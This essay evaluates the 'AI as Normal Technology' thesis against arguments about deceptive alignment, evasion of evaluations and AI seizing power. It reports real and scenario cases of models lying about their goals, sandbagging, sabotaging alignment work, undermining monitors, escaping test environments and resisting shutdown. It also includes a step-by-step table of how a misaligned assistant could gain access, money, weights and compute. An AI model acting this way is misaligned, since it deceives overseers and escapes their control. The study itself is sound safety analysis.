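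The figures on Tesla's safety are hard to interpret. In July its AI chief said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In November *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relayed a count of eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Tesla decides which incidents it considers notable, and the crash count comes without the mileage or the causes, so it doesn't give a crash rate. Still, years of scrutiny have not kept Tesla from expanding.

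Uber has returned to the self-driving business by offering rides in other companies' vehicles. It now has more than 30 self-driving partners, according to Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) reports that it has also pledged $10 billion towards a plan for 120,000 robotaxis. Uber lost its place as a developer because of a lax safety culture, but it may still profit from the industry.

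Four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of money or engineering skill, and Alphabet could afford to let Waymo take its time. The best evidence that safety affected how the companies fared is Cruise, which fell behind largely because a regulator revoked its licence.

Driving is also an unusually favourable case because crashes are visible and people can usually trace them to a particular car and company. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what appears in people's feeds are a kind of AI, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more heavily. Many people blame these algorithms for serious social harm, but researchers still disagree about how much they cause. As a result, companies have not suffered the immediate reputational damage that follows a crash, and regulators have been slow to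 act. Transport also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the car's early decades, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A system of the second kind might, for example, give slightly bad financial advice to millions of people and do a great deal of damage without any single event that a regulator could investigate. They therefore want governments to gather evidence early and companies to be more open. Their account of market incentives is most convincing where harm is quick, visible and easy to trace.

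### Behaving well until it matters

A deceptively aligned system would try to hide any harm it did until it had enough power. If its owner sent it to buy paperclips, it would obey the traffic laws and pay for them, and the owner would then give it a bigger job. People who extend trust in stages can remove systems that behave badly in early trials, but they would promote this one along with the trustworthy ones.

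A clean trial record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the system can recognise trials. Suppose an ordinary fault makes a system misbehave on one task in a hundred. Its chance of completing 300 trial tasks without misbehaving is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record is good evidence that it doesn't have the fault. Now suppose the system recognises nine in ten of the trial tasks as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Its chance of misbehaving on any one trial task falls to one in a thousand, and its chance of passing all 300 rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If it recognised every test, it would always pass, however many tasks the testers added.

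Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour. They regard deception as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before release and throughout a system's use. They argue that the people looking for deception have several advantages. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, which they cannot do with a human suspect, and advances in AI also improve the tools for detecting deception. If a deceptive system still gets through, they expect outside protections, such as a bank's own security, to limit the harm.

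Testers have caught a good deal of misbehaviour by AI models. MIRI, citing an Anthropic report, says that an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, hid its abilities and left itself secret notes. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Rein (October 2026) said in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one case at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

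These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can detect deception, and the OpenAI monitor is an example of the continuing oversight they recommend. But testers can count only the deception they discover. Rein also warns that records are useful only if the AI system can't tamper with them, and wants developers to protect monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

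Developers now typically have one advanced AI system review another's actions and reasoning, much as Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, and that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. In summer 2026, AI companies quickly tightened their restrictions after agents broke out of tests and reached real systems. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) similarly concludes from these incidents that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

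Tests of AI models are becoming less informative. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with the help of an AI model, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. The review also says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently.

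A model can suspect a test without being deceptive. It may behave just as it would have anyway, and a model that suspects tests everywhere might behave well in real work too. But a good test result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it believes the situation is real. Developers can make tests more realistic, but the AI Security Institute's incident shows that realism can be dangerous, since its agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

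Moving in stages still gives some protection against a deceptive system. If the company never raises the payment limit above what it can afford to lose, a system that behaves well for years so that it can steal later will gain little by waiting. This protection comes from the limit, not the trial period, and would fail if the system found a way around the limit.

### Is catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk?

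Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative when people don't know whether it is real but could find out through further observation. In early 2025, for example, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements. Further observations resolved the uncertainty. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the future is open and more observation probably won't settle the question.

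"AI as Normal Technology" defines a risk as speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could provide the answer. The paper puts misalignment in this category because the paperclip scenario rests on assumptions that may not hold for the AI systems people build. It also rejects attempts to assign this risk a probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor fixed rules to work from. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

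The AI Futures Project replies that the category is incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war also differ widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in such a war. Whether a nuclear war happens could also depend on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader, Xi Jinping, plans to invade Taiwan soon. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war, and of AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers the difference one of degree.

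This objection seems largely right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory strengthens it. They argue that AI's effects depend on what people choose to do with it. If so, the risk of catastrophic misalignment, like the risk of war, depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, such as how much access companies will give their systems. Their distinction works better for narrower questions that researchers can investigate now, such as whether a particular training method produces deceptive models.

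The AI Futures Project also argues that dismissing speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. It cites a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries. The growthers were right, and by the time the assumptions had been proved it was late to prepare. The AI Futures Project concedes that critics could accuse it of ignoring scares that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It answers that it asks only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty, and that people who are very unsure about a danger should not act as if they were certain they were safe.

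However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not tell policymakers to ignore misalignment. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it inferred this advice, since "AI as Normal Technology" never explicitly gives it. The essay calls for more research on AI risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It opposes restricting who may build or release powerful AI on the basis of a danger that may not exist. The practical disagreement is about whether to accept burdensome restrictions before the evidence is available.

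In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that fears of AI systems deceiving people and avoiding shutdown to protect their goals would matter only "in a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that six years later researchers were finding deception, scheming and shutdown avoidance in large models, although it was unclear whether harm would follow. These findings make some of the assumptions behind the paperclip scenario more credible, but they do not show that such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. Research may also take longer to settle that question than the comparison with YR4 suggests, because a model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

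## The objection that AI could take power without permission

Slow adoption and staged trust protect people through human decisions about how much power to give an AI system, such as a finance director's decision to leave a payment limit unchanged. If a system can gain power without such a decision, then even if institutions are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, their caution would restrain only the systems that wait for approval.

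### The first case and the last adopter

In their April 2025 debate, Cotra and Narayanan discussed companies run entirely by AI, which Narayanan expected to arrive gradually over decades. Cotra replied that the two of them were "almost flipping between existential and universal quantifiers", that is, between claims about at least one case and claims about every case. Full automation can't happen until the most conservative adopters in medicine, law and other regulated fields accept AI, but a catastrophe could begin with one system in one place. Figures such as the share of work hours that AI assists describe typical adopters, and they could stay low for years after the first dangerous use.

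Cotra was especially worried about illegitimate and harmful uses, because regulation and people's preferences do not hold these back the way they hold back helpful uses. A hospital has to satisfy its regulator before it lets an AI system prescribe drugs, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's records without anyone's approval. Her argument applies to both human criminals and misaligned AI, but it is stronger for human criminals because there is no doubt that they exist and are motivated by money.

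Narayanan asked Cotra to be specific about the harms. He thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape, but that the world was terribly prepared for pandemics even without AI. Cotra then asked him to imagine a randomised trial in which AI talked ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, and whether he would then support pausing AI development until people had closed the gaps. He preferred to tighten other controls, such as checks on the materials, and hoped that regular testing would give warning long before AI reached that point. But he could see a case for some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and the best open models lagged behind the frontier. If open models did not lag, attackers would have the ability anyway.

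So Narayanan accepts that a single dangerous use could justify drastic action. He and Cotra disagree mainly about how much warning people would get. She fears that companies will apply AI almost exclusively to their own research for a few years, so that outsiders see little before the effects arrive all at once. He expects progress to be continuous, partly by default and partly because people can choose to do research in ways that keep it continuous. He added that calling for burdensome precautions without a gradual, observable measure has the same structure as warning that aliens might land tomorrow. His argument supports developing better measurements, but it isn't evidence that progress will be gradual.

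### The objection in five premises

Cotra made her case in conversation and did not set it out formally. Written as a series of premises, the seizure objection runs as follows:

1. Slow adoption limits only those uses of AI that need an adopter's consent.
2. Some ways of gaining power need nobody's consent.
3. A capable, misaligned AI system would have reason to use them.
4. They could yield enough power to stop people from correcting the system.
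5. This could happen before defences adapt.

If all five are true, slow adoption is not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The claim about slow adoption is the easiest to defend, provided that "consent" means informed consent, which someone who has been tricked has not given. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that risks arise mainly from deployment. Deployment includes use by a developer's own staff, so such a risk can arise before the public adopts anything.

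Some routes to power need no consent. Human criminals already use theft, intrusion, fraud and blackmail. How far current AI systems could get by these means on their own is a separate question that researchers can test.

The premise about motive requires that some system end up with aims that conflict with people's, and that taking power serve those aims better than waiting for people to grant it. The usual argument, which generalises from the paperclip story, is that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so many kinds of misaligned system would have reason to acquire them. Even the people who worry most about misalignment rely on judgement to estimate how likely it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the scenario's AI was misaligned mostly because that was the team's median view when they began.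 He described himself as "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

Even a misaligned system may do better by waiting. If its owners are about to give it more authority, trying to seize power puts that at risk. Seizure makes most sense for a system that expects people to discover its aims, retrain it or replace it. Slow adoption could strengthen this motive, because a system has less to gain from waiting when people are reluctant to give it power. But it would also start with less access, which would make seizure harder.

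The weakest premise is that these methods could yield enough power to prevent correction. Thieves steal large sums every year, and hackers run their programs on other people's machines, but they remain within reach of the authorities. Starting from very little, an AI system would have to gather resources faster than people could discover and remove them, until even governments that knew about it could not stop it. This would be much easier for a very capable system, but then the argument depends on how capable AI becomes, which Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute.

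Defences could fail to adapt because AI progressed too quickly, or because they relied on AI systems that sided with the attacker. Cotra raised the second possibility with Narayanan, who hopes that people will use increasingly strong AI to defend against increasingly strong AI. She said that if the systems were misaligned and collectively very powerful, they might coordinate to undermine human control. AI Futures Project similarly thinks defence might be possible if only some AIs were misaligned, but not if both the attacker's and the defender's were. This scenario rests on the large assumption that systems from separate developers would go wrong at the same time and then cooperate. Lifland told AXRP that he was quite uncertain how far the success or failure of alignment would be correlated across different AIs.

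### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagined an AI system with "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarises these powers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Such a system could improve its own design, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, quickly become rich and develop weapons that overpower armies. It could also plan well enough to avoid attempting anything that people might detect and stop. A system with all these abilities would not need permission to take power, but anyone who doubts that such a system is possible has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

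In his report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith divided the case into separate premises and gave each a probability. Doubts about individual premises quickly lower the probability of the whole argument. Someone who gave each of the five premises above an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who was certain of the two about consent and gave the other three 50% each would arrive at about 13%.

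Karnofsky's own contribution was to argue that superintelligence isn't necessary. He asked what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as people but there were a great many of them, all working against humanity. His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Using figures from an earlier forecasting report by Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore supply

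10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky chose figures to fit human-level AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of Cotra's report. Using the central estimate for that number alone would cut the result to about 30 million copies, but he notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would raise the total above his original figure.

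Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gives a more recent estimate of similar size in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although he adds that they may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

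Both estimates describe copies running on the developer's own computers. They show how large a workforce a company could create, but a system that had broken away would need to find hardware elsewhere. Karnofsky describes two ways AI systems might break away.

In one scenario, companies run huge numbers of AI systems because the systems are profitable. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. A few are caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AI. To survive a shutdown, the systems would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers safely. Human allies might rent it for them, or the systems might use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do their jobs.

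In Karnofsky's other account, people are cautious and run only a few human-level systems. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because a single system could copy itself onto computers that nobody was using for AI. He borrows an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If he is right, slow adoption could make it easier for a rogue system to seize power, because more spare computing power would be available to it. The argument seems less persuasive than it did in 2022 since, by Lifland's account, the leading AI companies now control most of the specialised chips.

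Karnofsky deliberately leaves motive aside by asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. His essay therefore supports the premise that AI could gain enough power, but provides no evidence that any system would try. His argument also depends heavily on coordination. He accepts that a balance of power among many AI users is normally a reasonable answer to horror stories, and rejects it here only because he assumes the AIs would side with each other.

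Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to a picture closer to Bostrom's in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aaronson's blog post of the same name describes the book's scenario, in which an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and then releases self-replicating nanotechnology. A commenter replied that such predictions leave out whatever tools people will have developed by then for controlling AI, and compared this to predicting an asteroid strike a hundred years from now while assuming no progress in deflecting asteroids.

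The comparison works only if people have time to prepare. A commenter on *The Problem*, an online essay on the danger of AI takeover, argued that if systems roughly as good as people at research, programming and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world. People could use the earlier systems to find security flaws and to study how AI goes wrong. If the gap lasts only months, as in *AI 2027*, they may not have time to do much of this.

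### An office assistant seeking independence

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI assistant to answer emails, book travel and order supplies. The assistant is misaligned, and its aims require it to keep running whatever the firm or the assistant's developer decides. To stay independent, it would have to survive attempts by both to shut it down. The table lists the broad steps it would need to take and what might stop it.

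| Step | Whose consent does it need? | Who might detect it? | What are the physical limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get access beyond its job | Nobody's, if the firm's security is weak | The firm's technical staff | Almost none |
| Get money | Nobody's for theft, but customers' for earnings | Victims, banks and auditors | Almost none |
| Obtain a copy of its own model | The developer's, unless it steals the model | The developer's security team | The size and location of the files |
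| Find computers to run on | A rental company's, perhaps under a false identity, or nobody's for hacked machines | The rental company or the machines' owners | A limited supply of suitable chips |
| Get people to help | The helpers', though they may not know whom they are helping | The helpers and anyone they tell | The speed at which people work |
| Survive a serious attempt to shut it down | Suppliers' or a host government's | Everyone looking for it | Electricity, repairs and replacement chips |

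Needing consent would do little to stop the assistant from taking most of these steps. Where it does need somebody's agreement, it could often get it by deception. Karnofsky points out that customers can usually rent server time without appearing in person. But earning money may be harder than it looks. Narayanan told Cotra that a successful company needs an edge over its competitors, and he asked how an AI could have one if everyone else could use a copy of it.

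Obtaining a copy of its own model would probably be the hardest of the early steps for an office assistant. The model usually runs in the developer's data centre, so the assistant would have to break into the developer's computers as well as the firm's. This obstacle disappears if the model is open, because anyone can download it. The obstacle is also much smaller for a system that already works inside the developer, which is one reason critics worry more about AI companies' internal use of their models than about office assistants.

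The longer the assistant goes on, the more likely somebody is to detect it. If there were a 1% chance of this each day, its chance of going unnoticed for a year would be 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5%. But Cotra's point about the first case applies here too. If a thousand systems made independent attempts under the same conditions, about 25 would last the year. The rest would be discovered, and people would have to ignore a great deal of evidence to be unprepared for the next one. A seizure without warning therefore requires either a system that is much harder to detect or success in one of the first few attempts.

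Physical limits matter most at the end. The assistant could hide for a while on a few rented machines, but it would need many more to grow. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped system could not take over many of the world's AI chips unnoticed and would probably fall behind the AI systems still inside the leading companies. He allowed that a system capable of making a biological weapon might not need to keep up with them, because it could use the weapon to kill or coerce the people who might stop it. Without such a weapon, the assistant would depend on people to supply electricity and replace broken hardware, and they could refuse once they knew what it was.

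### How much of the takeover in AI 2027 is seizure?

In most of the *AI 2027* scenario, people hand power over to AI. The scenario is easy to mistake for a story about AI seizing power because, in the one of its two endings that its authors thought more likely, an AI system kills almost everyone.

In June 2027 OpenBrain starts to use Agent-3 for strategic decisions. Staff are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term questions. This is much like the staged trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. By September its successor, Agent-4, is running the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 is misaligned but doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will trust it with more responsibility, including the design of the next model, as long as it appears aligned. Researchers then find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work. A joint committee of company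 and government representatives hears the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The grants of authority then become much larger. In November OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy over product development, lobbying and military research. By the middle of 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Military leaders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The government waives regulations in special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. Even in early 2030, a few months before it attacks with biological weapons, a later system called Consensus-1 gets permission before it expands into areas that people had kept for themselves.

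The AI systems also take power that nobody gave them. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's, and it gives its overseers needlessly confusing explanations of the work. Agent-5 undermines the systems that monitor it. American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side that the other side is building terrifying weapons. The two countries then agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, without knowing that both AIs are misaligned and made the deal for their own benefit.

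People in the story therefore know what access they are giving but are badly mistaken about what the AI will do with it. Their position resembles that of a company that chose to give an accountant control of its accounts, but would not have done so had it known the accountant would embezzle. *AI 2027*'s own summary says that humans "voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs", and that persuading people to deploy the AI widely isn't very difficult because they wanted to do it anyway. The full scenario adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

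This makes *AI 2027* more vulnerable to the argument from slow adoption than a story in which AI takes power without permission would be. If the committee had voted the other way, or the armed forces had taken ten years to approve Agent-5, Agent-5 would have had far fewer factories and weapons to turn against people. *AI 2027* therefore has to show that a company, a government and an army would adopt AI very quickly.

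Lifland explained on AXRP why they had the AI stay with its developer instead of escaping. An escaped AI may get caught, and people may unite against it, while one that stays can use the developer's computers and could gain influence in the company and then the government as leaders come to rely on its advice. He thought an AI would have the strongest reason to escape if it couldn't pass its goals on to its successor, since it would then lose by staying. He also thought competition between companies might make escape less attractive, since people could use other AIs to watch for rogue ones.

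AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a later scenario that is closer to seizure. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and shut it down. Agent-4 treats copying itself out of the company as a last resort, because it would then have little computing power, no allies and no excuse if caught. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with the AI at the leading Chinese company. When that company also prepares to shut it down, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small data centres around the world. In November 2027 it leaks itself onto public websites.

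Nobody authorises any of this, but Agent-4 still needs much more computing power. It contacts political leaders in several dozen countries and offers to help them keep up with the United States if they run it in their national data centres. Even people who take the possibility of seizure very seriously wrote a scenario in which the escaped AI asks governments for help. In this version, governments could still deny Agent-4 most of what it needs by refusing, although nearly all of them would have to refuse if one well-equipped host were enough.

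## The normal technology reply, and the rejoinders to it

Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about the economy and safety, though readers easily take the economic argument as reassurance about both. In the September 2025 guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they explain that the arguments share only a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. The economic argument is that more capable AI won't by itself overcome the barriers to its spread. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without aligning them, which Narayanan and Kapoor write "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. A reader can coherently accept either argument while remaining unsure about the other.

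The economic argument has been the more popular one. After the essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor talked to many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries and found that they already thought about adoption in much the same way. Their experience is good evidence of how slowly organisations change, but not of whether an AI system could break into their organisation next year.

A system that steals a password gains access without anyone choosing to adopt it, so only the safety argument can answer the seizure objection. Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that attempts to take power would fail, or at least that people would stop them before they became catastrophic.

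### Assuming that every model can escape

Narayanan's argument allows for AI systems escaping from their developers' computers. In an April 2025 debate, Cotra asked him how well AI systems might learn to survive in the wild, make money and avoid shutdown. He replied that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself. Cotra asked whether he believed this of current models or was just being careful. He said he was partly being careful, but he also thought that a safety measure that depends on escape being difficult will fail all at once. If a developer relies on containing a model, nobody outside will have prepared for its escape.

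Events in July 2026 made the assumption look sensible. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited and many people called the incident a "warning shot". The models do not seem to have been seeking independence. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue. The incident is therefore good evidence that models can break out of a test, but much weaker evidence that an escaped model could keep itself running against its developer's wishes, because cheating on a test doesn't require that.

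Narayanan's assumption is also narrower than it may seem. He allows that a model might end up running on somebody else's computers, but not that it would then have money, allies or control of anything important. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes from an obscure user and copies itself. They treat this as misalignment, and say that the main defence against it lies outside the AI system.

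### Defences where the harm would happen

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "downstream defence" to mean protecting the places where harm would occur, such as a bank or hospital, instead of relying on the AI model to behave safely. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone's password. Email filters catch many of these messages, browsers warn people about malicious websites, operating systems block unauthorised access, and companies train their staff to be suspicious. None of these defences acts on any AI used to write the message. They were developed over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them strengthened against AI.

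"AI as Normal Technology" argues that developers probably can't make a model that refuses to help with phishing, because a model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Only the attacker knows how the steps of the attack fit together. A model could judge its users' intentions better if it knew much more about them, but giving it their personal data would create new security risks.

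This reasoning is stronger for misuse than for seizure. If a misaligned system plans the whole theft itself, its developer might be able to find information inside the system about how the steps fit together. Monitoring and alignment could therefore do more against a misaligned system than against a human criminal who hands a model one innocent-looking task at a time. But once a system has escaped, its developer can no longer monitor it, while a bank's own security still works.

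Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on defence in depth, or several layers of protection. Suppose that to steal from a company, an AI system has to get past a second sign-in check, the bank's fraud filter and an accountant who reviews new payees. If each layer stops nine attempts in ten and the layers fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if a single skill, such as perfectly imitating the finance director, defeats all three, as many as one in ten could succeed. How much extra layers help therefore depends on how different the layers are and on whether the attacker is good at everything or only some things.

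### Resilience and the "immune system"

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of their policy proposals. They use the definition given by the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Marchant and Stevens compare it with three other ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, and making people liable for damage. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it.

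In "AI as Normal Technology", resilience means both limiting the damage when harm occurs and making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model. A hospital that keeps paper copies of its prescriptions, for example, can go on treating patients after an attack shuts down its computers. It doesn't need to have predicted whether the attacker would be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system.

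Narayanan's "immune system" is supposed to build up these defences while models are still weak. If the first model to spread is extremely strong, people face a much harder problem with no practice. The Hugging Face incident fits the immune system idea fairly well, because a company suffered an intrusion, the damage was limited, and everyone else learned that such attacks were possible.

But an immune system works when later infections resemble earlier ones. Companies that learn to detect clumsy intrusions may still miss skilful ones, and a misaligned system with good judgement might make no attempt until it could succeed. People also have to act on what they learn. The most serious limit is that resilience means recovering, so it can't help with a seizure of power that leaves people unable to recover.

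By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI. This neglect is a reason to invest in resilience, but it also means that the defences the reply depends on do not fully exist yet.

### Why restricting AI might make society more fragile

Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI would, with few exceptions, make AI risks worse in the long run. They call these policies nonproliferation. Such limits are an obvious precaution if an escaped system could be catastrophic, and governments could impose them by requiring licences, controlling chip exports or prohibiting developers from publishing their models for anyone to download.

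"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether governments could enforce restrictions on who can build or obtain capable models. Knowledge of how to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would require ever more intrusive surveillance. If the restrictions did succeed, a few companies would supply nearly everyone. A flaw in one model would then expose every product that used it, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the most advanced models, and people who trusted the restrictions might neglect other defences. If someone then leaked or stole a model, the restrictions would fail suddenly and society would be unprepared.

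Defenders would also lose useful tools. Google has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software, which a model that refuses to look for flaws can't do. Attackers with enough money could still train their own models. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considers the July incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and had its safety features turned off, so Hugging Face presumably could not have used it to find its own weaknesses first. But releasing that model to everyone would have given it to criminals too, so the incident supports early access for defenders more clearly than it supports open release.

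AI Futures Project finds it surprising that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would make society better able to respond to emergencies. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after a large attack would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Sanctions would surely be easier to enforce with only a few banks, but a failure at one of them would do more damage. The two sides are concerned with different kinds of emergency. Many suppliers and practised defenders help when a model is stolen or a widely used one has a flaw, while having few places where a system could run helps when the authorities need to shut down one that has escaped. An AI seizing power could involve either problem, and probably both, since the system would have to escape before anyone needed to track it down and shut it down.

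AI Futures Project adds that it does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. It expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open models do, and prefers rules for companies and treaties between countries. This removes only some of the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licences and export controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course, in case these models make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But as they recognise elsewhere in the essay, nobody can control how far a model spreads after its release, so a government that changed course could forbid new releases but not recall earlier ones.

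### Defending against an intelligence service

AI Futures Project's best-known objection to downstream defence comes from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. He said that a good password and some care with strange emails will probably protect you unless your adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Nothing will protect you from Mossad, which can do things like replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. AI Futures Project thinks that advanced AI would be an adversary like Mossad, and that strengthening email filters against it is like relying on an encrypted web connection to stop Mossad.

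Behind the joke is an argument about three assumptions that ordinary security can safely make:

- Defenders know who some of their friends are. For example, nobody worries that the spam filter is plotting against them.
- No attacker will devote a whole country's resources to a single victim.
- A hacker may escape justice for a time, but can't overthrow the legal order that makes hacking a crime.

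AI Futures Project argues that a hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies can't rely on them either, so they care a great deal about something like alignment. However good the CIA's computer security is, it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies.

The comparison assumes a level of capability that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. It also conflates capability with power. Mossad is formidable partly because a government gives it money, staff and legal protection, and an escaped AI system would begin with none of these. Intelligence services also fail, even against weaker opponents.

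The point about employees is harder to answer, because it concerns systems that are already inside an organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that banks control dishonest employees without being able to read their minds. They give each person limited access, require two people to approve large payments and bring in outside auditors. This is control without alignment, and it works fairly well because most employees are honest, or at least unlikely to conspire with the auditor. If the clerk, the approver and the auditor were all copies of one misaligned model, their three signatures would provide no real check. A bank could reduce this danger by keeping people in some of the roles or using systems from different developers.

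### How long control could last

The AI Futures Project values control mainly as a way to gain time, and in one ending of *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The group accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became very intelligent or capable of acting independently, but it expects AI to advance well beyond that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control of AI to last because they think people who use AI will remain about as capable as AI acting alone. Most of the disagreement depends on whether that prediction is right. Arguments about security methods can't settle it, because both sides agree that the methods are useful against systems near the human level, and neither has tested them against systems far above it.

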